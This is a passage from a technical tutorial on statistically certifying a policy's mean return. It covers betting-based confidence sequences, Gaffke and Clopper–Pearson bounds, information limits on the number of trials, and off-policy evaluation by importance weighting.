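The gambler chooses λ before seeing X and may use the earlier returns to do so. For a lower bound, λ lies between 0 and 1/m, so the capital can't become negative. The product s = λm is the share of the capital that the gambler loses if the return is 0. In terms of s, the factor is 1 − s + s·X/m.

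The average factor is exactly 1 for every stake if the true mean is m, and at most 1 if the true mean is lower. The gambler therefore cannot expect to profit from betting against a true hypothesis with any strategy.

Suppose m is 0.5 and the returns arrive in the order of the example sample, starting with 0.62, 0.71 and 0.78. A gambler who stakes everything multiplies the capital by 1.24, then 1.42, then 1.56, and has 2.75 after three rounds. A gambler who stakes half has 1.12 after the first round, 1.36 after the second and 1.73 after the third. The first gambler has 23.1 after seven rounds, while the second has 18.0 after all ten.

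At α = 0.05 the engineer rejects a candidate mean once the capital reaches 1/α = 20. The first gambler's capital reaches 20 after seven trials, so the engineer can conclude that the mean exceeds 0.5. The second gambler's capital is still slightly below 20 after ten trials.

### Why the engineer may stop at any time

The capital after any fixed number of rounds is an e-value, meaning a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, it then reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so its reciprocal is a valid p-value.

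Jean Ville proved a stronger result in 1939, now called Ville's inequality. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose that the gambler stops betting once the capital reaches 1/α. Stopping does not make the game profitable, so the expected capital after n rounds is still at most 1. If the capital reaches 1/α within n rounds with probability p, the expected capital is at least p/α. Hence p is at most α for every n.

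The engineer then inverts the test as in section 1, playing one game against each candidate mean, all with the same returns. After each trial, the lower bound is the smallest candidate whose gambler has never reached 1/α times the starting wealth. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler betting against the true mean ever reaches that wealth is at most α. The bounds therefore form a confidence sequence, meaning that all of them are correct at once with probability at least 1 − α.

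The engineer can stop when the bound reaches the threshold, when the budget runs out, or when the robot breaks. She can also extend a test that falls just short. For example, if the capital against the threshold is 12 after the planned trials, she can run more trials while the gambler keeps betting from 12 towards the required 20.

The proof assumes only that each return has mean μ given the earlier ones, so the returns need not be independent or identically distributed. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note that an adversary could choose the distribution of the next return after seeing the bets, as long as its mean is μ. Reusing one random seed still breaks the guarantee, because the repeated returns do not have mean μ given the earlier ones.

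### What repeated looks cost

According to *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), peeking at the data to choose the sample size is a well-known form of p-hacking. The resulting error is easy to calculate for pass/fail trials. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 0.8 and the policy's true rate is just below it. The engineer computes the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound after every trial and certifies the policy as soon as the bound reaches 0.8.

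The second column below gives the number of trials at which the bound first allows certification with a given number of failures. The third gives the probability that the engineer has certified the unsafe policy by then. The last column is for a gambler who always stakes half the capital, which grows by a factor of 1.125 after each success and halves after each failure.

| Failures | Trials needed, Clopper–Pearson | Error probability with a look after every trial | Trials needed, betting |
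|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4.4% | 26 |
| 1 | 22 | 7.0% | 33 |
| 2 | 30 | 8.6% | 40 |
| 3 | 37 | 9.8% | 47 |
| 4 | 44 | 10.8% | 53 |
| 5 | 50 | 11.8% | 60 |
| 6 | 57 | 12.5% | 67 |

By the 57th trial, the fixed-sample bound's total error probability is two and a half times the stated 5%. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) reports that, for fixed-sample intervals, the probability of at least one wrong interval grows to 1 if monitoring never ends. The betting rule keeps the total below 5% however long monitoring continues. It needs 12 more trials than Clopper–Pearson when there are no failures, and about ten more when there are a few.

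Staking half suits a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, since that stake makes the capital grow fastest on average. If the engineer has no such guess, the gambler can divide the initial capital among all stakes from 0 to 1 and let each portion play on. As Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales*, explain, earlier work by Francesco Orabona and Kwang-Sung Jun implies that this kind of strategy retains at least 1/(2√(n + 1)) of the capital that the best constant stake would have earned. In place of ln(1/α), the logarithm of the best stake's capital must then reach

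ln(1/α) + ½ ln(n + 1) + ln 2.

For the example sample, this gives a lower bound of 0.51, compared with 0.617 from Gaffke's method. With 1,000 trials, the margin is about 1.5 times what it would be without the two extra terms. This ratio grows slowly because the number of trials appears in those terms only inside a logarithm. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) describes a sequence whose width stays below twice that of the fixed-sample normal approximation while the sample grows by a factor of 100,000.

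A confidence sequence is unavoidably wider than a fixed-sample interval, because its width can shrink no faster than √(ln ln t / t) after t trials, while the width of a fixed-sample interval can shrink like 1/√n.

### Choosing the bets

Every strategy that ignores future returns gives a valid bound, so the engineer can choose one purely for tightness. When λ is small, ln(1 + y) is close to y − y²/2, and the logarithm of the final capital is approximately

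λS − λ²V/2,

where S is the sum of the differences X − m and V is the sum of their squares. The gambler wants this to reach ln(1/α) with the smallest possible S. That requires

λ = √( 2 ln(1/α) / V ), which gives S = √( 2V ln(1/α) ).

For candidates near the true mean, V is close to nσ², so the margin is approximately σ√(2 ln(1/α)/n). This is the main term of the known-variance formula in section 2, but here the gambler does not need to know σ.

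Waudby-Smith and Ramdas estimate the variance from the earlier returns and update λ after each trial. For a fixed number of trials, they use n times the estimate in place of V. For a confidence sequence, they use t·ln(t + 1) times the estimate at trial t, so the bets shrink as the test continues. They also limit the stake to a half or three quarters of the gambler's wealth, because a gambler who stakes everything cannot recover from a return of 0.

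That limit matters in a small sample. When their fixed-sample rule is applied to a lower bound alone, the estimated bets for the example sample exceed the limit from the first trial onward, so the gambler stakes the maximum every time. The bound is 0.49 with a limit of one half and 0.57 with a limit of three quarters. Staking everything would give 0.617, the same as Gaffke's bound, but the engineer would have to choose that stake in advance.

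A betting bound can also depend on the order of the returns. Suppose the trial that returned 0.62 had instead ended in a crash and scored 0. If the crash came in the first trial, a gambler who stakes everything would lose all the capital, and the bound would be 0. If it came in the last, the bound would already have reached 0.617 after nine trials and would stay there. When the returns are independent, the engineer can remove the effect of order by averaging the final capital over many random orders, but the result is then valid only at the planned sample size. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that this averaging neither helps nor hurts their empirical Bernstein interval.

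The same game works when the engineer draws without repetition from a fixed library of test scenarios. If the N scenarios have mean m, the returns already seen determine the mean of the remaining scenarios, and the gambler bets against that number. If the example sample covers ten of only 20 scenarios, staking everything gives a lower bound of 0.66 on the library's mean, up from 0.617, because half of the library's returns are already known.

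### No other e-value does better

Hoeffding's proof uses the e-value e^(λ(X − m) − λ²/8) instead of the betting factor 1 + λ(X − m). Clerico (2024), in *On the optimality of coin-betting for mean estimation*, proves that betting factors are sufficient, because for every e-value that tests whether the mean of one return is m, some betting factor is at least as large at every possible return.

The proof is geometric. Each betting factor, plotted against X, is a straight line with height 1 at X = m. Suppose an e-value E exceeded each of these lines at some value of X. Then one of the lines would lie below E at two values of X, one on each side of m. A policy whose returns take only those two values can have mean m. Under this policy the line would average 1, so E would average more than 1 and would not be an e-value.

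Hoeffding's e-value illustrates the result. With m = 0.5 and λ = 1, it equals 0.54 at a return of 0, 0.88 at a return of 0.5 and 1.455 at a return of 1. The betting factor with λ = 0.92 equals 0.54, 1 and 1.46 at the same three returns. A gambler using Hoeffding's e-value loses 12% of the capital when the return equals m, although such a return is no evidence against the candidate. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) includes Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals as special cases of a general betting framework. Clerico's theorem identifies the part of that framework worth using.

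Clerico extends the theorem to any number of trials when each return has mean m given the earlier ones. The theorem does not hold for independent trials from a single distribution, because that stronger assumption allows e-values that no betting strategy matches. A method such as Gaffke's can also exploit independence without using e-values.

### Betting towards a fixed number of trials

An engineer who will run exactly n trials can bet more effectively by taking into account how many are left. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, explain the idea with a fair coin that doubles or loses the amount bet. A gambler who must double their capital on the last toss should bet everything. With two tosses left, a capital of 1 and a target of 4/3, the gambler should bet 1/3. Heads reaches the target immediately, while tails leaves 2/3, which the gambler then bets in full to try to double it.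 This succeeds with probability 3/4, the highest that Markov's inequality permits.

STaR stands for "sequential target-recalculating". Before each trial, the method calculates how much the capital W must still grow, 1/(αW), and how many trials remain. The bet is approximately

λ = √( 2 ln(1/(αW)) / (remaining trials × estimated variance) ).

The gambler stops after reaching the target and bets more aggressively when time is running out, so the capital usually ends at either 0 or 1/α. If it always did so when the candidate is the true mean, the test would wrongly reject that mean with probability exactly α. Voráček and Orabona prove that recalculating the target in this way never loosens Hoeffding's bound and sometimes tightens it.

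In the STaR-Bets paper's experiments with beta-distributed and pass/fail returns, the method gave tighter bounds than those of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas and the 2021 bound of Phan and colleagues, even for the samples of 10 to 50 trials that the Phan bound was designed for. On pass/fail data it often gave shorter intervals than Clopper–Pearson, which is possible because its result depends on the order of successes and failures, and that order acts like a random number.

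Voráček and Orabona prove a margin close to σ√(2 ln(1/α)/n) for large samples, but only for a simpler version of STaR-Bets that does not recalculate the target. They call this width optimal, but reaching a given margin at 95% confidence with this guarantee takes about 2.2 times as many trials as with Gaffke's bound, whose margin approaches that of the normal approximation. STaR-Bets also yields a confidence sequence, but its early bounds are loose because it chooses bets to tighten the bound at the final trial. They recommend other methods for continuous monitoring.

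Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, closed the gap in November 2026. They start from the best test for normally distributed data with known variance. At each moment during that test, there is some probability, given the data so far, that it will end in rejection. If the candidate is true, this probability starts at α, neither rises nor falls on average, and ends at 0 or 1. Dividing it by α gives a capital that starts at 1 and ends at 0 or 1/α. Their gambler places the bets that would reproduce this capital:

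λ = φ(z) / ( p·√(remaining trials × estimated variance) ),

where p = αW, z is the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. At the start of a 95% test, the numerator divided by p is 2.06, compared with 2.45 in the STaR formula. Once the capital is halfway to its target, the two numbers are 0.80 and 1.18. STaR's gambler therefore bets too much for the usual confidence levels.

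With these smaller bets, the margin for independent, identically distributed returns has the same limit as Gaffke's. The guarantee still requires only that every return have the same mean given the earlier returns. In simulations of 99% intervals for nine distributions, the method beat STaR-Bets for all sufficiently large samples and was competitive with Gaffke's. A version that also draws random numbers to set the final rejection thresholds beat both. With the whole error level assigned to the lower side, the method without random numbers gives a lower bound of 0.617 for the example sample because it stakes nearly everything in every round.

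### The best stake in hindsight, SymPol and Gaffke

Ville's inequality does not apply if the gambler sees all the returns in a fixed sample before choosing the constant stake that would have earned the most. Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003 that, for independent returns from one distribution, the capital from this stake still reaches 1/α with probability at most α. Gaffke conjectured the same without requiring identical distributions.

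Ming and colleagues proved both versions with a larger statistic, SymPol, the one behind the dependence-tolerant bound in section 5. Divide each return by the candidate mean to get Eᵢ = Xᵢ/m, and let Aₖ be the average product of k different Eᵢ, with A₀ = 1. SymPol is the largest of A₀, …, Aₙ. For any constant stake s, multiplying out the gambler's capital gives

Π(1 − s + sEᵢ) = Σₖ C(n, k) sᵏ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ Aₖ.

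The coefficients are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the capital is a weighted average of the numbers Aₖ. The capital therefore cannot exceed the largest Aₖ, whichever stake the gambler picks in hindsight.

The remaining step is to show that SymPol itself rarely reaches 1/α. The stopping argument behind Ville's inequality requires only that, among the cases in which no Aₖ so far has reached 1/α, the next one is no higher on average than the current one. Ming and colleagues prove that this holds when each Eᵢ has mean at most 1 given all the others, a condition they call co-validity. The sequence A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ can meet this requirement without being the capital of a fair game. For example, if E₁ and E₂ are each 0 or 2 with equal probability, then A₁ = 2 guarantees A₂ = 4.

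Independent trials satisfy co-validity, and so do some dependent ones. Suppose ten trials share the same weather, which changes how variable the returns are but not their mean. If the trials are independent given the weather, SymPol remains valid. Co-validity is stricter than the condition for betting with stakes fixed in advance, which conditions only on earlier returns. In one example that meets only the weaker condition, E₁ is 0 or 2 with equal probability. If E₁ is 2, E₂ is 1; if E₁ is 0, E₂ is 8 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise. Each has mean 1 given the past, but the best capital in hindsight reaches 2 with probability 9/16, more than the permitted one half.

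SymPol also covers independent trials with different means and bounds their average. It therefore gives a valid lower bound on the average of 0.8 for the delivery robot with different day and night means, which Gaffke's theorem does not.

When the trials are independent and share one mean, *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* proves that, on every sample,

Gaffke's p-value ≤ SymPol's p-value ≤ the p-value of the best constant stake in hindsight.

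Gaffke already knew that the first p-value is never larger than the last. Smaller p-values give higher lower bounds, so Gaffke's bound is always at least as tight as the other two. This ordering holds for any observed values, including dependent data, but a smaller p-value is useful only if it is valid. In the counterexample above, all three p-values are too small too often to be valid.

The three agree when every return is at least the candidate mean. The best stake is then 1, and each p-value equals mⁿ divided by the product of the returns. They also agree when no return exceeds the candidate, in which case all three equal 1. All ten example returns lie above 0.617, so the three bounds coincide there. Replacing the return of 0.62 with a crash separates them:

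| Method | Example sample | With one crash |
|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 0.617 | 0.52 |
| SymPol | 0.617 | 0.48 |
| Best constant stake in hindsight | 0.617 | 0.47 |
| Stake of three quarters, fixed in advance | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Stake of one half, fixed in advance | 0.49 | 0.43 |

In large samples, SymPol and the best stake in hindsight both have margins of about σ√(2 ln(1/α)/n), which remain wider than Gaffke's. Ming and colleagues compared these three methods with STaR-Bets and the interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas on five distributions. Gaffke's interval was the shortest in every comparison, although each comparison averaged only five repetitions.

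The engineer therefore has little reason to bet when trials are independent and the sample size is fixed in advance. Betting is the right choice when she wants to stop early or extend the test, or when earlier results affect later trials without changing their mean. For example, a tester might use past failures to choose the next route from a set of routes on which the policy has the same mean return. If the number of trials is fixed but this kind of dependence is possible, the method of Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas keeps the guarantee with almost no loss of tightness in large samples.

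## How tight the bounds are and how many trials they require

The width of a confidence interval usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a method whose intervals are twice as wide needs about four times as many trials to reach the same precision. In November 2026, Abraham measured the widths of nine 95% intervals on a problem small enough to solve exactly. Each trial scores 0, ½ or 1, and a computer goes through every possible outcome of the n trials to find how often each interval contains the true mean. Abraham repeated the calculation for 3,321 distributions spread evenly over the possible ones. The table gives the average width of seven of the intervals and their lowest coverage for any distribution.

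| Interval | Width, n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 30 | Lowest coverage, n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0.268 | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.954 |
| Betting (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas) | 0.797 | 0.592 | 0.323 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.946 |
| Anderson | 0.802 | 0.648 | 0.426 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Hoeffding | 0.878 | 0.728 | 0.470 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.847 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
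| Student's t | 0.619 | 0.451 | 0.251 | 0.061 | 0.118 | 0.314 |
| Normal approximation | 0.454 | 0.378 | 0.237 | 0.061 | 0.118 | 0.314 |

The first five intervals have guaranteed coverage, and Gaffke's is the narrowest of them at every sample size. The betting interval's coverage of 0.946 comes from numerical approximations in the comparison. At 30 trials, Hoeffding's interval is 1.75 times as wide as Gaffke's, so it would need about three times as many trials to match it. At five and ten trials, the empirical Bernstein interval always covers the whole range. Giving up the guarantee by using Student's t makes the interval only 4% to 6% narrower than Gaffke's.

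These averages include many distributions with high variance, such as the returns of a policy that scores 0 or 1 at random. A policy worth certifying usually has high returns that vary little, and Hoeffding's fixed margin compares even less well in that case.

*A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* simulates larger samples, comparing Gaffke's interval with Austern and Mackey's, which has the same limiting width, on six distributions with 25 to 1,000 trials. Austern and Mackey's interval was between 1.18 and 4.40 times as wide, although it was computed on a coarse grid that somewhat overstates its width. For uniform returns, Gaffke's interval had an average width of 0.122 at 100 trials and 0.037 at 1,000. The normal approximation with known variance gives 0.113 and 0.036, so the guarantee widens the interval by 8% at 100 trials and 3% at 1,000. The increase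 is larger when returns vary little. For returns concentrated around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.08, it is 57% at 100 trials and 13% at 1,000, because most of the width then allows for extreme returns absent from the sample.

Gaffke's method is also conservative on smooth distributions. In the same paper's experiments with samples of 30 observations from seven continuous distributions, the 5% test rejected a true hypothesis only 1.6% to 2.8% of the time. An engineer who does not know the distribution cannot safely tighten the bound to make up the difference, because the error probability for pass/fail returns can already come very close to 5%.

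### Why Student's t and the bootstrap fail

Student's t lower bound is the sample average minus a multiple of s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation. If a policy fails rarely, most small samples contain no failures, so s underestimates the true standard deviation.

The lowest coverages in Abraham's table come from this effect. The 3,321 distributions form a grid on which every probability is a multiple of 1/80. One of them describes a policy that scores 1 with probability 79/80 and 0 otherwise. With probability (79/80)¹⁰ = 0.882, ten trials contain no failure, so s is 0 and the interval shrinks to the single point 1, which misses the true mean of 0.9875. The coverage is therefore at most 0.118, which matches the table. The same calculation gives 0.061 for five trials and 0.314 for thirty. A finer grid would give lower figures. For a policy that fails once in a thousand trials, the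 coverage with ten trials is at most 1%.

In that example the interval misses the mean by only 0.0125, and the policy may well be safe. The error matters more when the mean is below the threshold. Suppose the required success rate is 0.95 and a policy's true rate is just under it. An engineer who uses Student's t at α = 0.05 certifies this policy with the following probabilities:

| Trials | Failures allowed by Student's t | Probability of certifying the unsafe policy |
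|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% |
| 30 | 0 | 21% |
| 100 | 2 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 39 | 6% |

The bootstrap has the same weakness. It draws many new samples, with replacement, from the observed returns and uses the spread of their averages to set the bound. A failure that is missing from the original sample is also missing from every new one, so after ten successes every resampled average is 1.

On the example sample, Student's t gives a lower bound of 0.773 and the bootstrap about 0.78, compared with 0.617 from Gaffke's method. If the policy crashes and scores 0 in 10% of trials, and its other returns resemble the example sample, its true mean is 0.756. About 35% of ten-trial tests of this policy contain no crash. If one of these tests produces the example sample, Student's t and the bootstrap both give lower bounds above the true mean. Gaffke's bound is lower because the method includes an extra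 0, which accounts for a crash not yet seen.

### When the usual methods are good enough

With enough trials and a distribution without rare extreme outcomes, the average is close to normally distributed and Student's t works well. Phan and colleagues accept that most practitioners are satisfied with it in such cases. They cite the common rule that more than 30 observations are enough, but also show a log-normal distribution whose sample average is still visibly skewed after 80 observations. The rule can fail badly for a policy with rare failures, as the 21% error at 30 trials in the table above shows.

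Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied the normal approximation for language-model benchmarks, many of which now have only tens or hundreds of questions. They drew 100 success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. On a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, some of the normal intervals extended outside the range from 0 to 1 and others had zero width.

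Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide and recommend either Edwin Wilson's approximate interval from 1927 or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform distribution over success rates. They judge intervals by coverage averaged over many success rates, which suits a researcher who reports scores for many models. For a safety certificate, however, the error level must hold for the particular policy under test. To certify a success rate of 0.95 at α = 0.05, Wilson's one-sided bound requires 52 trials without a failure, and a policy with a rate just below 0.95 passes that test 6.9% of the time. The Bayesian bound requires 58 trials and has an error probability of 5.1%. Clopper–Pearson requires 59, only one more than the Bayesian bound, and keeps the error probability below 5%.

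The evidence from medical imaging is more favourable to the usual methods. André and colleagues took the scores of 19 models on 12 tasks that involve outlining organs or tumours, fitted a smooth distribution to each set, and drew 10,000 samples from each distribution. For the mean of a common overlap score, Student's t covered the true value 92.5% of the time at n = 10, compared with 88% to 89% for the bootstrap methods. The differences had largely disappeared by about n = 50. Hoeffding's interval was typically more than three times as wide as the t or bootstrap intervals, which is hard to justify for an average case.

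These figures are medians, and some cases did much worse. For one skewed distance score, a quarter of the cases had coverage below 92.5% until the sample reached about 125. André and colleagues traced many of the worst failures to outliers in the scores and, in a parallel study of classification, to unbalanced test sets. Their simulations also treat the fitted distribution as the truth, and that distribution leaves out any rare failure that never occurred in the original test set. The study therefore cannot measure how often an interval would miss such a failure.

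### From width to the number of trials

The number of extra trials a loose bound requires is easy to calculate when returns are pass/fail. Suppose the required success rate is 0.95, the policy's true rate is 0.99, and α = 0.05. The policy is safe, so the engineer wants a test it will probably pass.

For an observed rate of 0.99, Hoeffding's margin must shrink to 0.04, which takes 937 trials, as in section 2. Because failures come in whole numbers, the exact minimum for at least an even chance of passing is slightly lower, at 925 trials. Passing then requires at most nine failures, which happens 55% of the time. Anderson's formula gives the same bound as Hoeffding's on pass/fail data, so it requires just as many trials. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the low variance of the results and needs 327 trials for an even chance.

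For the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Gaffke's bound equals on pass/fail data, the engineer can choose from a list of tests:

| Trials | Failures allowed | Probability that the policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

An even chance of passing requires only 59 trials, about one-sixteenth of the number Hoeffding's bound requires. The 153-trial test has an error probability of 4.94%, which is the probability that a policy with a success rate of 0.95 fails three times or fewer. The 0.99 policy passes this test with a probability of 93.1%. Hoeffding's bound requires 1,182 trials to give that policy the same chance of passing, nearly eight times as many.

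The engineer should pick the number of trials from such a list. With 152 trials, the bound allows only two failures, because allowing three would raise the error probability to 5.1%. Allowing two gives an error probability of 1.7%, but the safe policy then passes only 80% of the time. With 153 trials, the bound allows three failures, and the safe policy passes 93% of the time.

### The information limit

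No method can reduce the number of trials indefinitely, because a safe policy and an unsafe one can produce the same results. The limit depends on how quickly their results diverge. A success is 0.99/0.95 = 1.042 times as likely for the 0.99 policy as for one with a rate of 0.95, so each success is weak evidence that the policy is safe. A failure is five times as likely for the 0.95 policy. The relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of these ratios when the true rate is 0.99:

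0.99 · ln(0.99/0.95) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.05) = 0.0247.

At α = 0.05 the evidence has to favour the safe policy by roughly 20 to 1. Since ln 20 is 3.00, collecting that much evidence takes 3.00/0.0247, or about 121 trials on average. In general, the information limit is

n ≈ ln(1/α) / KL(P, Q),

where P is the true distribution of returns and Q is the nearest unacceptable one, meaning the distribution with a mean at or below the threshold that has the smallest relative entropy from P.

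Deep, Bassamboo and Juneja (2026), in *Asymptotic optimality theory of confidence intervals of the mean*, derive their results from an inequality that holds at every sample size. Let β be the probability that a valid method certifies the safe policy. The method certifies the unacceptable one with probability at most α. Reducing n returns to a yes-or-no verdict cannot make the two policies easier to tell apart, so for β above α

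n · KL(P, Q) ≥ β ln(β/α) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/(1 − α)).

As β approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches ln(1/α), which gives the 121 trials. The inequality requires at least 103 trials for a 93% chance of passing and at least 34 for an even chance. The 59-trial test can therefore succeed more than half the time without contradicting the limit.

The inequality leaves a gap between 103 trials and the 153 that Clopper–Pearson needs. For pass/fail returns, the Neyman–Pearson lemma closes this gap. It gives the test with the highest chance of certifying the 0.99 policy while certifying the 0.95 policy at most 5% of the time. With 152 trials, the highest chance is 92.8%, even if the engineer uses random numbers in deciding whether to certify. So no valid method can reach 93.1% with fewer than 153 trials, and Gaffke's bound needs exactly 153.

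Deep and colleagues use their inequality to describe how intervals behave as α becomes very small. If the number of trials grows more slowly than ln(1/α), every valid interval expands to the whole range. For example, ten perfect returns support a lower bound of at most 0.74 at α = 0.05, but only 0.25 at one in a million and 0.06 at one in a trillion. If the number of trials grows in proportion to ln(1/α), the interval stops shrinking at a positive width (section 5). If the number of trials grows faster than that, the interval shrinks to the true mean. Deep and colleagues also prove that intervals based on relative entropy, such as the kl bound in section 2, attain the smallest possible width in the proportional case. This result covers methods whose endpoints settle at fixed values, including the standard ones.

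The analysis also allows the cost of a trial to vary, as it does when some robot runs take longer than others. In the limit, only the average cost matters. If a trial takes two minutes on average, the 121 trials require a budget of about four hours. This result assumes cost and return are independent, which would be false for a robot whose failed runs end early.

For returns between 0 and 1, the nearest unacceptable distribution has to be found among all distributions on that range. Deep and colleagues use a known formula for the smallest relative entropy to a distribution with mean m or less:

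max over λ of E[ ln(1 + λ(X − m)) ], with λ between 0 and 1/m.

This is the average growth rate of the gambler's capital in section 6 under the best constant bet. Suppose a policy produces the ten returns of the example sample with equal probability, and the threshold is 0.8. The best bet is then the gambler's whole capital, and the growth rate is the average of ln(X/0.8), or 0.0397. The information limit at α = 0.05 is therefore about 75 trials. The nearest unacceptable policy has slightly lower returns and also crashes in about 3% of trials, scoring 0, so most of the trials are needed to rule out crashes, even though none has occurred.

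Gaffke's bound comes close to this limit. If a test produced each of the ten returns equally often, the bound would reach 0.8 at 80 trials. The empirical Bernstein bound would need 360, and Anderson's and Hoeffding's would again need more than 900.

### Smaller safety margins and stricter error levels

When the true mean is only slightly above the threshold, the relative entropy is approximately δ²/(2σ²), where δ is the gap and σ the standard deviation of the returns. The information limit is then about

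n ≈ 2σ² ln(1/α) / δ².

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of trials needed if σ stays the same. For pass/fail returns, σ also rises as the success rate falls towards the threshold, so the number more than quadruples. The table shows the trials needed for at least a 90% chance of certifying a success rate of 0.95 at α = 0.05. The larger figures are rounded.

| True success rate | Information limit | Gaffke or Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
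|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 58 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 121 | 153 | 1,150 |
| 0.98 | 247 | 311 | 2,200 |
| 0.97 | 613 | 830 | 5,200 |
| 0.96 | 2,659 | 3,700 | 22,000 |

Lowering α costs much less, because the limit contains only its logarithm. For a true rate of 0.99 and the same 90% chance of passing, the required number of trials rises as follows:

| Error level α | Information limit | Gaffke or Clopper–Pearson | Failures allowed |
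|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93 | 105 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 121 | 153 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 186 | 229 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 279 | 356 | 6 |

Cutting the error level from 5% to 0.1% requires 2.3 times as many trials. Halving the gap, by lowering the true success rate from 0.99 to 0.97, requires 5.4 times as many. An engineer whose policy succeeds 97% of the time may therefore do better to improve it before testing, because raising its success rate to 98% would save about 520 trials.

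## Certifying a policy from data gathered by a different policy

So far the engineer has run the policy she wants to certify, but sometimes running an untested policy is dangerous or expensive. One that doses an anaesthetic or steers a robot among people could cause harm during the test, and one that chooses advertisements badly loses money. In many such cases an older policy is already in use and has produced thousands or millions of records. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how well a different policy would perform. The policy that produced the records is called the behaviour policy, and the policy whose mean return the engineer wants to bound is called the evaluation policy.

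*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such an estimate can guide deployment. A narrow confidence interval above the behaviour policy's mean return suggests that the new policy is safe to deploy, while a wide one means that the data are inconclusive.

### Reweighting the returns

The old records contain too many trajectories that the new policy would rarely produce and too few that it would often produce. Importance sampling corrects the balance by giving each trajectory a weight: its probability under the evaluation policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Each of these probabilities is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the world's probabilities for its responses, such as where a robot ends up after a turn. The world responds in the same way to both policies, so its probabilities cancel. For a trajectory with states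 s₁, …, s_T and actions a₁, …, a_T, the importance weight is

w = Πₜ e(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ),

where e and b are the action probabilities of the evaluation and behaviour policies. The engineer needs no model of the world to compute w, but she must know b.

Multiplying the return R by w gives the importance-weighted return. Its average under the behaviour policy is the mean return μ of the evaluation policy:

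E_b[wR] = Σ P_b(τ) · (P_e(τ)/P_b(τ)) · R(τ) = Σ P_e(τ) · R(τ) = μ,

where the sums cover all trajectories τ. A lower bound on the mean of wR is therefore a lower bound on μ.

Suppose a delivery robot passes two junctions and can take a shortcut or the main road at each. The behaviour policy takes each shortcut with probability 0.2, and the evaluation policy takes each with probability 0.8.

| Route | Probability, behaviour | Probability, evaluation | Weight | Return | Weighted return |
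|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| First shortcut only | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second shortcut only | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Main road throughout | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.031 |

The evaluation policy's mean return is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.804. Averaging the last column with the behaviour policy's probabilities also gives 0.804, although the behaviour policy's mean return is only 0.564.

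### Actions missing from the data

The calculation assumes that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the evaluation policy might take. If the old robot never took the second shortcut, the weighted returns would average 0.116 instead of 0.804, because no recorded route would include that shortcut.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) proved in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that a gap of this kind can only lower the mean of wR. Each missing trajectory removes a term P_e(τ)·R(τ) from the sum for μ, and these terms are never negative because returns are at least 0. A valid lower bound on the mean of wR is therefore also valid for μ, though it may be too low to be useful.

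To bound μ from above, the engineer should weight the shortfall 1 − R and convert its lower bound as in section 1, because an upper bound on the mean of wR would not remain valid. Missing trajectories then raise the upper bound on μ, which makes it more conservative.

### Why long trajectories strain the bounds

In the two-junction example, 72% of the mean comes from a route that appears in only 4% of the records. A sample of ten trials misses this route two times in three, and the weighted returns in such a sample average about 0.24.

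Each further step multiplies the weight by another ratio. With 20 junctions, the largest possible weight is 4²⁰, or about a trillion. A typical trajectory of the old policy takes four shortcuts and has a weight of about 0.00000006. Of all the old policy's trajectories, 99.7% have weights below 1. The average weight is still exactly 1, so almost all of that average comes from trajectories the engineer will probably never see. The variance of the weight is about 17 billion.

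The difference between the policies matters as much as the number of steps. If the old policy took each shortcut with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.6, the largest weight after 20 junctions would be 38, and the variance of the weights would be only 1.2.

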